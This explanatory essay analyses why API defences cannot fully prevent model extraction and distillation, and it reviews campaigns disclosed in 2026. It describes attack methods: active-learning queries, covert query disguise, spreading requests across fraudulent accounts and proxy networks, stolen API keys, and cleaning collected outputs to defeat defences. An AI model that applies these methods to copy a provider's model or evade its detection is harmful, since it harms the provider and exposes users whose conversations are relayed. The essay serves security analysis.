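# Why no defence fully prevents model extraction through an API, and what detection and deterrence can achieve

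## What it means to extract a model through its API

Model extraction means using a machine-learning model's outputs to reconstruct the model or reproduce its abilities, without access to its stored parameters. It is a problem for companies that keep a model on their own servers and sell answers from it. A customer who saves enough questions and answers can train a second model on them, and collecting them looks much like ordinary use. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, 2025) calls this functionality extraction, to distinguish it from attacks that recover a model's private training data or hidden instructions.

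### What the provider keeps and what it sends

A neural network does arithmetic in a sequence of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers *a*, computes *g*(*Aa* + *B*) and passes the result on. *A* is a grid of numbers (the weights), *B* is a list of offsets (the biases), and *g* is a fixed function such as the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The entries of *A* and *B* across all the layers are the model's parameters, and they contain what the model has learned. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the model's outputs with examples and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimated in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that a leading model's parameters probably fill a file of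 several terabytes.

The provider keeps that file private and offers an API (application programming interface), through which a customer's software sends requests to the model on the provider's servers and receives its outputs. A request and its response make up one exchange.

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then selects one. Some APIs return these probabilities, or the highest few, along with the text. They add a good deal of information, including how the model ranks the answers it did not give. For example, when a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra", the probabilities might show that it gave Canberra 0.93 and Sydney 0.05.

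Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, the intermediate text in which the model works towards its answer. Companies usually hide the full trace from users, according to *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. Customers may get a summary or nothing. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls the withheld trace "protected reasoning".

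### How a student learns from a teacher

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a copier can do this when it sees only the teacher's text. The copier sends queries to the teacher and stores each query with its response. It then trains the student on these pairs and tests it on questions it was not trained on. In the paper's comparison of attacks, the teacher was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the student was a Llama model with 8 billion, and the standard number of queries was 1,000.

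The training step is ordinary supervised learning. At each position in the teacher's text, the student assigns a probability *s*ₖ to every possible next token *k*, and the algorithm reduces the loss −Σ *y*ₖ log *s*ₖ, where *y*ₖ is the target. A copier who has only the text sets *y* to 1 for the token the teacher wrote and to 0 for all others, so training makes that token more probable. A copier who also has the token probabilities can use them as *y*, so the student learns about many tokens at each position. Google researchers used the teacher's probabilities in this way when they introduced distillation in 2015, for image and speech recognition. Toner explained that with today's language models, the word mostly means prompting one model for outputs that can serve as training data for another. Reasoning traces make richer training data because the student can imitate the steps as well as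 the answer.

A copier can use a teacher's outputs at several points in a student's training. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, divides that training into two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In post-training, the developer refines it, partly by having it imitate good solutions and partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving hard problems. A teacher can write material for either phase or remove errors from an existing dataset. It can also grade the student's own attempts, in which case the copier may collect little more than scores.

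### Parameters, matching outputs, and abilities

Someone copying a model through its API may want its parameters, a model that gives the same output as the original on each input, or only the original's abilities in some field such as coding. Some of these goals are much harder than others.

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) explained in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* that, for many kinds of network, the exact parameters cannot be recovered from outputs alone. If a neuron computes ReLU(2*x*) and the next layer multiplies the result by 3, replacing the 2 with 4 and the 3 with 1.5 leaves the output the same for every *x*. Reordering the neurons inside a layer doesn't change the output either. Countless sets of parameters therefore produce identical behaviour, and a copier can at most find one of them, because no query can distinguish it from the others.

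Even this can take too many queries to be practical. Jagielski and colleagues constructed two-layer networks, 3*k* neurons wide, that return a non-zero value on at most a *p*⁻ᵏ fraction of possible inputs, where *p* is the number of values each input feature can take. A copier needs on the order of *p*ᵏ queries to find those inputs. With 8-bit image pixels (*p* = 256) and only 30 neurons, that is about 10²⁴ queries. This is a deliberate worst case, and real networks can be far easier to copy. The same researchers recovered the weights of two-layer networks directly from high-precision outputs. The method in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) produced copies whose outputs differed from the original's by no more than 2⁻⁴⁵, except on perhaps one input in a billion. One way of checking such a copy over all inputs takes exponentially more work as the network grows, so the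 check was limited to small networks. For large language models, the known result is partial. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) cites 2024 work that recovered some of the weights of production models.

Fidelity is how closely a copy's outputs match the original's, input by input. Jagielski and colleagues measured it as the share of inputs, drawn from a chosen distribution, on which the copy and the original pick the same label. A faithful copy has to reproduce even the original's mistakes, which makes it useful to someone who wants to rehearse an attack on the copy before trying it on the original. Training a student model on the original's outputs is a poor way to achieve fidelity in the general case. For deep networks with random weights, a broad class of learning methods, including the standard one, needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with depth. Fidelity is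 also harder to define for a chatbot, because the same model may word its answer differently when asked twice.

Acquiring abilities is the easiest of the three, because the student only has to answer correctly. Suppose a teacher answers 90 of 100 test questions correctly. A student that also gets 90 right, but fails on ten different questions, is as able as the teacher but agrees with it on only 80. The student is a mediocre copy in terms of fidelity, but it would suit someone who wants to sell a competing product. Liu and colleagues score capability and fidelity separately, and in their experiments the ranking of the attacks changed with the measure.

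This last goal drives the present concern. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns aimed at its Claude models' coding, tool use, and agentic reasoning, meaning the ability to carry out long, multi-step tasks. The Frontier Model Forum also lists mathematical and scientific reasoning and image interpretation as common targets. Copying these capabilities does not require the teacher's parameters or its particular errors, so the hardness results above, though sound, give a provider little reassurance.

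### Permission, and theft by intrusion

Most distillation is unobjectionable. Google distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash series. Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, distilled its premium model into smaller ones that anyone can download, and OpenAI has offered its business customers tools for distilling its models. These are all examples of authorised distillation, which the developer of the teacher model either does itself or allows.

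Adversarial distillation is distillation without the provider's permission, usually at scale and covertly. The technique is the same as in permitted distillation, but the contract differs, and often the means of getting access does too. Definitions vary. CNAS reserves the term for copying on behalf of foreign adversaries or firms under their jurisdiction. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses the term "illicit" distillation and limits it to covert, industrial-scale campaigns. Academic researchers distil commercial models too, and Toner observed that people largely accept this as long as the result does not compete with the provider's product. The Frontier Model Forum sees part of the harm in the fact that a student model can pick up a teacher's skills without the safety measures around them.

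Extraction also differs from theft of the stored parameters. A thief who breaks into the provider's systems and takes the file has the whole model at once and can run and modify it without limit. Toner was firm that distillation cannot steal a whole model in this way, because it supplies training data and the copier still needs a model to train, computing power and people who know how to use both. Encryption, staff vetting and guarded servers protect the file, but a copier who works through the API never accesses it. In the campaign OpenAI described in September 2026, the operators obtained what they wanted by manipulating their interactions with the model, without breaking encryption or compromising a database.

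### From prediction services to chatbots

Research on the problem began with much smaller models. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) studied services that let customers train simple predictive models and, in some cases, charge others for each prediction. The services returned a confidence value with every answer. For a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no questions, that value is *c* = 1/(1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *β*)), where *x* is the input and *w* and *β* are the parameters. This rearranges to a linear equation, log(*c*/(1 − *c*)) = *w*·*x* + *β*. A model with *d* input features has *d* + 1 unknown parameters, so *d* + 1 random queries are normally enough to solve for all of them. The researchers attacked models they had trained in their own accounts. They needed 650 queries and 70 seconds to copy a digit classifier on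 Amazon's service, and 4,013 queries to copy a decision tree on BigML. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. By 2019, Jagielski and colleagues were attacking an image classifier trained on a billion proprietary images. They trained a student model on the classifier's outputs instead of solving equations.

Language models made it cheap to train a student model. In March 2023 a Stanford group released Alpaca, a small Meta model that it had trained further on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. Vicuna followed within weeks, trained on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. In February 2026 Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese AI companies, and in September it attributed 151 million to Alibaba alone. That same month the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US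 cybersecurity agency CISA jointly accused six Chinese companies of systematic extraction, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on the country's AI development.

### What a perfect defence would have to do

A perfect defence would keep the service useful to strangers and make copying impossible. Anyone could open an account without proving good intentions and get answers as good as the undefended model's, but no collection of exchanges, however large, would let a copier train a better student than it could have trained without them.

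Either condition is easy to meet alone. A provider can prevent copying through its API by switching the API off, or keep its service fully useful by taking no precautions. Much of the difficulty in meeting both comes from serving strangers, since a company with a dozen customers it knew well could rely on contracts and audits. Much also comes from the range of copiers that the second condition covers. A passive copier trains on whatever it receives, while an adaptive one filters, reweights or cleans the data in response to the defence, for instance by having another model paraphrase every answer before training. A perfect defence would have to defeat both kinds, including copiers who spread their requests over thousands of accounts.

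Providers do not claim to have a perfect defence. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that no single safeguard is enough. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November, describes layers of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. Each layer can burden people who are not copying anything, and Toner warned the Senate that many ways of clamping down would probably flag legitimate activity too. The remaining questions are why a perfect defence is impossible, how much protection a provider can still achieve, and how much that protection would burden honest customers.

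## Why a useful API cannot rule out copying

The argument that no perfect defence exists rests on five premises:

1. An answer worth paying for carries information about how the model behaves.
2. An answer that informs a customer can also train a student.
3. The provider cannot see what happens to an answer after delivering it.
4. A copier's requests can resemble a customer's, and the copier can spread them over many accounts.
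5. The provider has to serve strangers in large numbers.

The provider sends out outputs that can train a student model and then loses control of them, so to prevent copying it would have to refuse copiers in advance. But it cannot reliably tell copiers from legitimate customers, and it cannot serve only people it knows, so some copier will get usable training data. All five premises are claims about how services work in practice, and any of them could be false for a particular service, which might then be defensible.

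### What three answers reveal

Customers pay for a model's answers because they cannot predict them. Each answer is produced by the model's parameters, so it rules out every set of parameters that would have produced a different answer. If the model is small enough, a copier can eliminate these sets by hand.

Suppose a lender's model estimates the probability that an applicant will repay, using two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂. The log-odds of repayment are *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*, and the copier knows this form but not the three numbers *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b*. The copier queries the input (0, 0), and the API returns 0.5. A probability of 0.5 means log-odds of zero, so *b* = 0. For (1, 0) the API returns 0.731, and log(0.731/0.269) = 1, so *w*₁ = 1. For (0, 1) it returns 0.881, and log(0.881/0.119) = 2, so *w*₂ = 2. The copier now has the entire model and no longer needs to pay for predictions.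 The recovery is exact if the API returns probabilities at full precision. With the three-digit figures here, the copier would get *w*₁ = 1.000 and *w*₂ = 2.002. Tramèr and colleagues used this method against commercial prediction services.

The obvious response is to return only a label, "yes" when the probability is above 0.5 and "no" otherwise. This permanently hides the scale of the weights. A model with weights of 10 and 20 gives the same labels as one with weights of 1 and 2, so no number of queries will reveal that the input (1, 0) had a probability of 0.731. But the labels still reveal where "no" turns into "yes". If the copier holds *x*₂ at 1, the label changes at *x*₁ = −2. Knowing that −10 gives "no" and 0 gives "yes", the copier can find this point by repeatedly halving the gap, trying −5 ("no"), then −2.5 ("no"), then −1.25 ("yes"), and so on. Twenty queries narrow the gap to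 about 0.00001. Another twenty with *x*₂ held at −1 locate a second point on the boundary, and two points determine the line. With about 40 queries instead of three, the copier gets a model that mislabels only inputs in a very thin strip along the boundary. More queries make the strip thinner but never eliminate it.

Machine-learning researchers call this active learning: the learner chooses each question based on earlier answers, usually where it is least certain. Twenty random points on the same stretch of line would leave a gap about one unit wide, roughly 100,000 times wider than the one above. Researchers developed active learning to reduce how many examples people have to label by hand, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues applied it to copying in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018). According to *ALDEN* (2026), they showed that asking about uncertain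 cases can dramatically reduce the queries needed to learn decision trees and half-spaces, which, like the lender's model, divide "yes" from "no" with a straight boundary.

These guarantees depend on the boundary having a simple shape, and they do not extend to a system that writes essays or code. Someone copying a language model can still choose which questions to ask, and can use the whole budget to copy one valuable ability. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* treats this threat as the most relevant to APIs.

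Copying relies on answers that carry information, so it would fail against a service whose outputs are too few or too coarse to learn from. A bank that tells each applicant "approved" or "declined" once a year reveals at most one bit per person each time, so a copier would need a great many applicants. A chatbot that writes pages of explanation on request reveals far more with each answer.

### From three parameters to a language model

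No one can solve for a large language model's billions of parameters in this way. The closest result is *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024), which extracted one layer from each of two older OpenAI models for under $20. But a copier doesn't need the parameters if it can learn which text the model tends to produce. Theorists have asked when it can do that efficiently.

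Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, proved that a copier can learn any model in a simplified class, to any desired accuracy, by submitting openings of its choice and receiving random continuations as text, without their probabilities. The class is defined using a table with a row for every possible opening of a text and a column for every possible continuation, where each cell holds the probability of that continuation after that opening. The model has rank *S* if some *S* rows are enough to build all the others as weighted sums. Roughly, everything in the text so far that affects what comes next fits into *S* numbers. The number of queries and the computing time grow polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of *S*, the vocabulary size, the text length and the inverse of the permitted error. The copier needs to choose the openings because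 some models in this class encode a problem that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve from random samples alone.

Liu and Moitra chose this class because they could prove things about it, and later work has come closer to real systems. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, built a similar table from logits, which are essentially the logarithms of the model's token probabilities. For a wide range of open models, a low-rank table approximated the real one well. The researchers could even generate a sensible continuation of one prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts. Two months later they proved, in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn any model with approximately this structure by querying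 its logits.

This theorem does not yet describe an attack on a commercial system. The algorithm needs the logit of every token in the vocabulary at each step, and most APIs return only a handful or none. The proof also requires the approximation error to shrink like a high power of 1/*d* as the rank *d* increases. In the billion-parameter open model that Golowich and colleagues measured, the error shrank like 1/*d*^0.1, so halving it takes about a thousand times the rank. Their demonstration used a simplified version of the algorithm on a tiny model that writes children's stories, and the copy produced readable but clumsy sentences. Still, the theorem undercuts the hope that language models are by nature too complicated to learn through queries.

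*Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies what a copier can learn when an API shows only the *K* highest-scoring tokens. Suppose the vocabulary has five tokens, and the API shows that the top two have relative weights of 6 and 1. Each of the three hidden tokens could have any weight from 0 to 1, so together they hold between 0 and 0.30 of the probability. The top token's own probability could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.86. In general, if the shown weights add up to *Z*, the smallest of them is *m*, and *M* tokens are hidden, the paper proves that the largest distance between two distributions that both fit the response is exactly *Mm*/(*Z* + *Mm*). A copier cannot reduce this uncertainty by doing more computation on that one response. For a small Qwen model with 20 scores shown, it averaged 0.908 on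 a scale from 0 to 1. It was much smaller, 0.176, when the API gave true probabilities instead of relative scores.

An API can provably hide most of a distribution, but the same experiments show that this may protect little. The researchers had trained the teacher model on school mathematics, which raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%, and then measured how much of that gain a student could acquire. A student that learned from the top scores on the mathematics problems acquired 12% of the gain, and one that saw every score acquired 56%. A student trained only on the text of the teacher's solutions, which any useful API has to return, acquired 96%. The setting favoured copying, since student and teacher started from the same base model and both were small.

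### Can an answer be useful and teach nothing?

The premise most open to dispute is that informative answers can also train a student model. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, defend it with the example of a mathematical proof. A researcher may ask for the proof for her work, and a copier may ask for the same proof to improve its own model. If the provider leaves out steps, it harms both.

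Leaving out steps is a crude measure, though. A person reads a proof for its content, while a training algorithm adjusts the student to every token, including the phrasing and layout. A provider might be able to exploit that difference, but the evidence so far is discouraging. *DistillGuard* (2026) reports that any rewording that kept a correct answer's meaning also seemed to keep its teaching value. Its experiments covered one type of copier, with teacher and student from the same model family, and the paper states explicitly that they do not prove such a defence impossible. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) describes a newer attempt, which changes the style of a response but keeps the answer correct when a detector flags the query as malicious. It builds on evidence that students gain much of their reasoning ability by imitating style. If a method of this kind still worked against a copier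 that rewrote every answer before training on it, the premise would be false. The provider would also need to flag the right queries.

For simpler models, Xian, Hong and Ding (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense*, worked out how much usefulness a service loses by altering its answers. They score both the service and the copy from 0 to 1. The service is scored on how often customers receive the answer the undefended model would have given, and the copy on how often it agrees with the undefended model on new inputs. A provider wants a defence that leaves the service with a higher score than the copy.

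Random errors harm customers more than the copier. If the provider reverses each yes-or-no label with a probability below one half, a copier with enough queries can still recover the model exactly. For example, if the provider reverses 30% of labels, customers get three wrong answers in ten. The copier fits a single consistent model to all its data, which averages out the errors and makes the copy more accurate than the service.

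The provider does better by concentrating its errors in one region. Suppose that region covers 10% of queries, and that inside it the API picks one of two possible answers at random. Customers then get the wrong answer 5% of the time. Suppose also that another model of the same kind agrees with the provider's model outside the region and disagrees with it everywhere inside. Both models fit the API's answers equally well, so the copier has to guess between them. The copy is perfect if the guess is right and errs on 10% of queries if it is wrong, so on average it errs on 5%, the same as the service. To lower the copy's average accuracy by one percentage point, the provider has to lower the accuracy its customers get by one point too.

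Xian and colleagues compared this prediction with published results for a defence that gave nearly random labels to inputs close to the decision boundary. After 1,000 queries, the service scored about 90% and the copies about 62%. As queries rose to 20,000, both scores moved towards 80%. The defence protected against a copier who made few queries, but that protection weakened as queries increased.

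The one-for-one exchange holds for yes-or-no classifiers, random queries and a standard way of fitting the copy. Other combinations can favour either the provider or the copier. In one of the paper's examples, a copy built from badly chosen queries scored 90%, while the service scored 98%. The result also depends on each label having one right value, so that any change to it is an error. A good written explanation can take many forms, so a provider of a language model has some room to alter its answers without making them wrong. The loss to customers could therefore be smaller than one for one, though no theorem yet establishes how much smaller.

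### After delivery

Once an answer reaches the customer's computer, the provider cannot see what happens to it. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) therefore assume that a copier has limited queries to the teacher and a limited supply of distinct prompts, but can filter and clean the answers and train the student on its own machines without limit. The provider cannot prevent or measure that work. When they tested one well-known defence, simple cleaning of the collected answers made the student significantly more accurate than the original evaluation had suggested. A customer can also pass stored exchanges to someone else, so the copier may never have held an account.

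A provider keeps more control when it sells a result instead of the model output used to produce it. A company whose model prepares tax returns can deliver the finished return and keep the intermediate steps private. It could also require business customers to let auditors inspect their training data, which is feasible with a few large firms. Neither arrangement suits a general-purpose API, which exists to send text to other people's software.

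### Requests that look like a customer's

A provider that cannot control its answers after delivery has to decide who receives them. The searches along a decision boundary described above would look odd, because few real customers ask about −5, then −2.5, then −1.25. Many proposed defences check incoming queries for such patterns. Cryptographers have studied whether a copier can always avoid producing them.

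*Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) starts from a different problem, in which a drug company pays an outside laboratory to run experiments but does not want the laboratory to discover what the company is learning. The company needs queries that are informative to it but meaningless to an observer who sees every query and response. The paper calls a method covert if it meets two conditions. First, the learner must end up with a model close to the best available of its type. Second, an efficient program that has seen only random examples must be able to produce a fake record of the exchange that no efficient observer can distinguish from the real one. The observer then learns nothing from watching that it could not have learned from random examples.

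They showed that this is possible for decision trees of reasonable size, under an assumption called learning parity with noise. Someone picks a secret string of bits and publishes many random strings. Each string comes with a bit that records whether it and the secret both have ones in an odd or an even number of positions, but some of these bits are wrong. If all of them were right, anyone could find the secret by solving linear equations. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can find it when some are wrong. A covert learner uses such a secret to make its queries look random and to interpret the responses.

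Karchmer then applied the idea to defences in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023). An observational defence tries to detect copying by analysing the distribution of a client's queries. It is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches copiers and stops them from reconstructing the model. If a strong form of the noisy-parity assumption holds, no efficient observational defence that meets even a basic form of completeness can also be sound for models that a polynomial-size decision tree can compute. According to the paper, copying would fail if a defence could hold every client to the kind of queries that honest clients send, and if the model were hard to learn from those queries. But an efficient defence can't enforce the first condition against a covert learner, because the learner's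 queries look honest.

Copying a chatbot may still be detectable despite this theorem. The decision trees it covers take strings of bits as input, and the disguised queries pass for uniformly random strings, which look nothing like English prompts. The paper extends the method to some other distributions, but only where input features vary independently and the function depends on very few of them. The theorem also applies only to defences based on queries alone, whereas a real provider also sees payment details, network addresses, timing and links between accounts.

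Copiers of language models have less need for covert learning, which is useful when ordinary examples teach too little and the learner has to ask unusual questions. A model trained on another language model's answers can learn a good deal from ordinary exchanges. Most of the requests in Vicuna's training data came from real ChatGPT customers, and no inspector could have found anything wrong with them. The volume of a large campaign is harder to disguise, but a copier can spread it across many accounts. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 averaged only about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily send.

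This premise would fail if the abilities worth copying could be learned only through requests that customers never make, or if the provider could reliably link the accounts that belong to one copier. Providers do link some of these accounts, but the theorems don't determine how often they succeed or how many honest customers they flag by mistake, which are empirical questions.

### Serving strangers

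Much of the argument would not apply to a provider that chose its customers. Suppose it sells a diagnostic model to twelve hospitals, under contracts that let it audit them. A sudden rise in one hospital's requests would stand out, and the hospital would have a lot to lose if caught passing on the answers. An employee, or an intruder who took over the hospital's account, could still copy the model, but the provider would have a realistic chance of noticing.

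The same measures are hard to apply to a service that millions of people can join with an email address and a payment card. Checking each customer thoroughly would cost more than many of them spend, and would turn away some who have good reasons for privacy. A provider can compromise by selling its most capable model only to organisations it has checked and offering a weaker one to everyone else. This protects the stronger model by making it less widely useful, so the trade-off between protection and usefulness remains.

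### Preventing copying and raising its cost

A provider that sells useful answers to strangers cannot guarantee that none of them will use those answers to train a student model, but copying can still be expensive. The lender's copier needed three queries when it received probabilities and about 40 when it received labels, and for a large model a similar increase could decide whether copying is practical. A polynomial bound in a theorem rules out exponential growth, but the bill could still be more than any company could pay. Libon and colleagues point out that writing good prompts at scale is also expensive enough that a copier may run short of prompts before it runs short of queries.

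The copy may also be incomplete, like the label-only copy of the lender's model or a student model that learns one ability and misses others. Collecting the data takes time, during which the provider may release a better model. The copier may also face closed accounts, lawsuits and government sanctions.

A copier decides based on the total of these costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a copy would save a company $2 million in development, and that training it takes 10 million exchanges at 3 cents each, or $300,000. A defence that doubles the number of exchanges raises the cost to $600,000, and the company still goes ahead. Suppose the provider also closes suspicious accounts, so that replacing them and varying the prompts adds 10 cents to every exchange. Copying now costs $2.6 million, more than it saves. Neither defence made copying impossible, and the doubling alone would not have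 deterred the company.

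## What known campaigns collected and what a copy is worth

Whether copying a model is worthwhile depends on how much data a copier can collect and how much that data improves the copier's own model. Since early 2026, three providers and three US agencies have published accounts of this data collection. Much less is known about how much the data helps, and people who train models professionally disagree about it.

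### The disclosed campaigns

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which in February 2026 attributed 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. In September it reported further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave volumes for five of them.

| Accused company | Anthropic's disclosure | Period observed | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | February 2026 | not given | over 13 million |
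| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | not given | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | not given | over 150,000 |
| Alibaba | September 2026 | May to July 2026 | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | September 2026 | May to July 2026 | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | September 2026 | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | September 2026 | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million |
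| Xiaomi | September 2026 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 |

The September volumes total about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total. At its average July rate, DeepSeek needed a little over four hours to collect as many exchanges as Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account per day. Some of the increase may come from better detection, since the figures include only exchanges that Anthropic noticed and could tie to a company.

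The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much training data a campaign collected. Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over 3 million exchanges made during ten days in June, but most of them cleaned up material Zhipu had already collected.

Anthropic said it was highly confident in these attributions and explained the basis for the February ones. It relied on network addresses, infrastructure and request metadata, and in some cases other companies had observed the same actors. The metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of the MiniMax campaign fitted the company's published product plans. Such evidence can be strong, but an outsider would need the underlying logs to check it.

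Google's threat intelligence team reported smaller-scale activity in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 12 February. According to the news site TechInformed, one finding was a cluster of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make Google's Gemini models reveal their reasoning. On the same day, OpenAI sent a memo to a committee of the House of Representatives. TechInformed reported that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of continuing to "free-ride" on American models and of using third-party services to hide where its requests came from. According to Just Security, OpenAI also told the committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access US models.

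On 30 September OpenAI described a campaign that it had stopped in July. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that low-level activity began on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the same extraction pattern, an average of only four per user. By 28 July the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot but could not tell whether the rest belonged to the same operation. It published no technical evidence for the link and told CyberScoop that it was withholding further details for security reasons.

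On 8 September, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI issued a joint cybersecurity advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. Anthropic's disclosures include all of these companies except StepFun. Anthropic also accuses Xiaomi and SenseTime, which the agencies did not name.

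The advisory's dates are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek continued to update both R1 and V3, so the agencies may have combined data for later versions with data for the originals. The agencies also wrote that the Chinese government likely knew about the campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that this is an inference and that the advisory offers no direct evidence of state direction.

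A Chinese embassy spokesman rejected the allegations. Independent researchers had objected to earlier US claims about Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. They saw no evidence of distillation, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). They objected before the September disclosures, which added volumes and methods but no data that outsiders could examine.

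### From access to a training set

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so companies there that want it usually go through a proxy network, a reseller's pool of accounts that forwards users' requests and hides their identity or location from the provider. The operators open accounts with false identities and stolen cards, or use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. According to SecureWorld, they charge a fraction of the official price. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

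Several companies may use the same network. Some of the accounts that carried Alibaba's requests also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so identifying a network is not enough to show which company is copying the model.

The copier then needs prompts to send to the model. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open language model Olmo 3, wrote in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that getting the prompts is often the hardest part of building a training set. A company with its own chatbot can take them from its users' conversations. Anthropic alleges that Xiaomi saved its users' coding sessions and replayed them through Claude. Anthropic also suspects that Xiaomi offered and later extended a free trial of its own model partly to gather such sessions.

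According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, who believed a Kimi or DeepSeek model had written the answers. Over ten days, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Forwarded and replayed conversations contained names, email addresses, company data and working passwords.

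After collecting the exchanges, a copier discards bad answers and puts the rest into a consistent form. Zhipu used Claude for this work as well, and ran 770,609 exchanges through its cleaning process in ten days. DeepSeek also had Claude grade responses against written criteria, and such grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

The last stage, training, takes place on the copier's own machines. Anthropic says that Alibaba used the transcripts to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that version within 24 hours.

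### Transcripts bought from intermediaries

A copier can also skip the first two stages by buying records of other people's exchanges with a model. Intermediaries that pass requests between users and a model can store both sides of the conversation, often without the users' knowledge, and sell the records. Anthropic reports that SenseTime bought such transcripts from data vendors and used them in its distillation. The transcripts came from people who had used Claude through third-party applications and routing services.

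According to Anthropic, MiniMax ran its own proxy service through a shell company that did not disclose its owner. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's. Anthropic inferred from this that the service was meant to collect exchanges for training.

This market is a serious problem for any defence that relies on finding the copier among a provider's customers. Suppose 2,000 programmers each send 500 requests through a reseller, which then sells the million exchanges to an AI company. That company has no account with the provider. The programmers were doing their ordinary work, so their requests would give a detector nothing to flag. The provider might notice the reseller and ban its accounts, but it cannot recall the exchanges already sold.

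A copier that buys a collection of exchanges gets whatever the users asked, which may not match the skills it wants. The collection also usually contains only what the provider chose to display. An intermediary that the copier controls, like the one Anthropic attributes to MiniMax, could improve the match by attracting a particular type of user. Anthropic gives no volume for SenseTime's purchases or MiniMax's service, so the 190 million exchanges it reported in September do not include them.

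### What the data can teach

In 2023, evidence suggested that a copy would be worth little. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's outputs. Human raters judged the results competitive with ChatGPT. But the models had learned ChatGPT's style without much of its knowledge, and more targeted tests showed that they had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks the training data did not cover well.

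Students now start from much stronger base models. The imitation data of 2023 consisted largely of chat answers, while the recent campaigns sought reasoning traces, code and records of long tasks carried out with tools, all of which show a student how to do the work. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reported that in OpenAI's experiments with coding and defensive security tasks, students trained on exact reasoning traces outperformed students trained on summaries.

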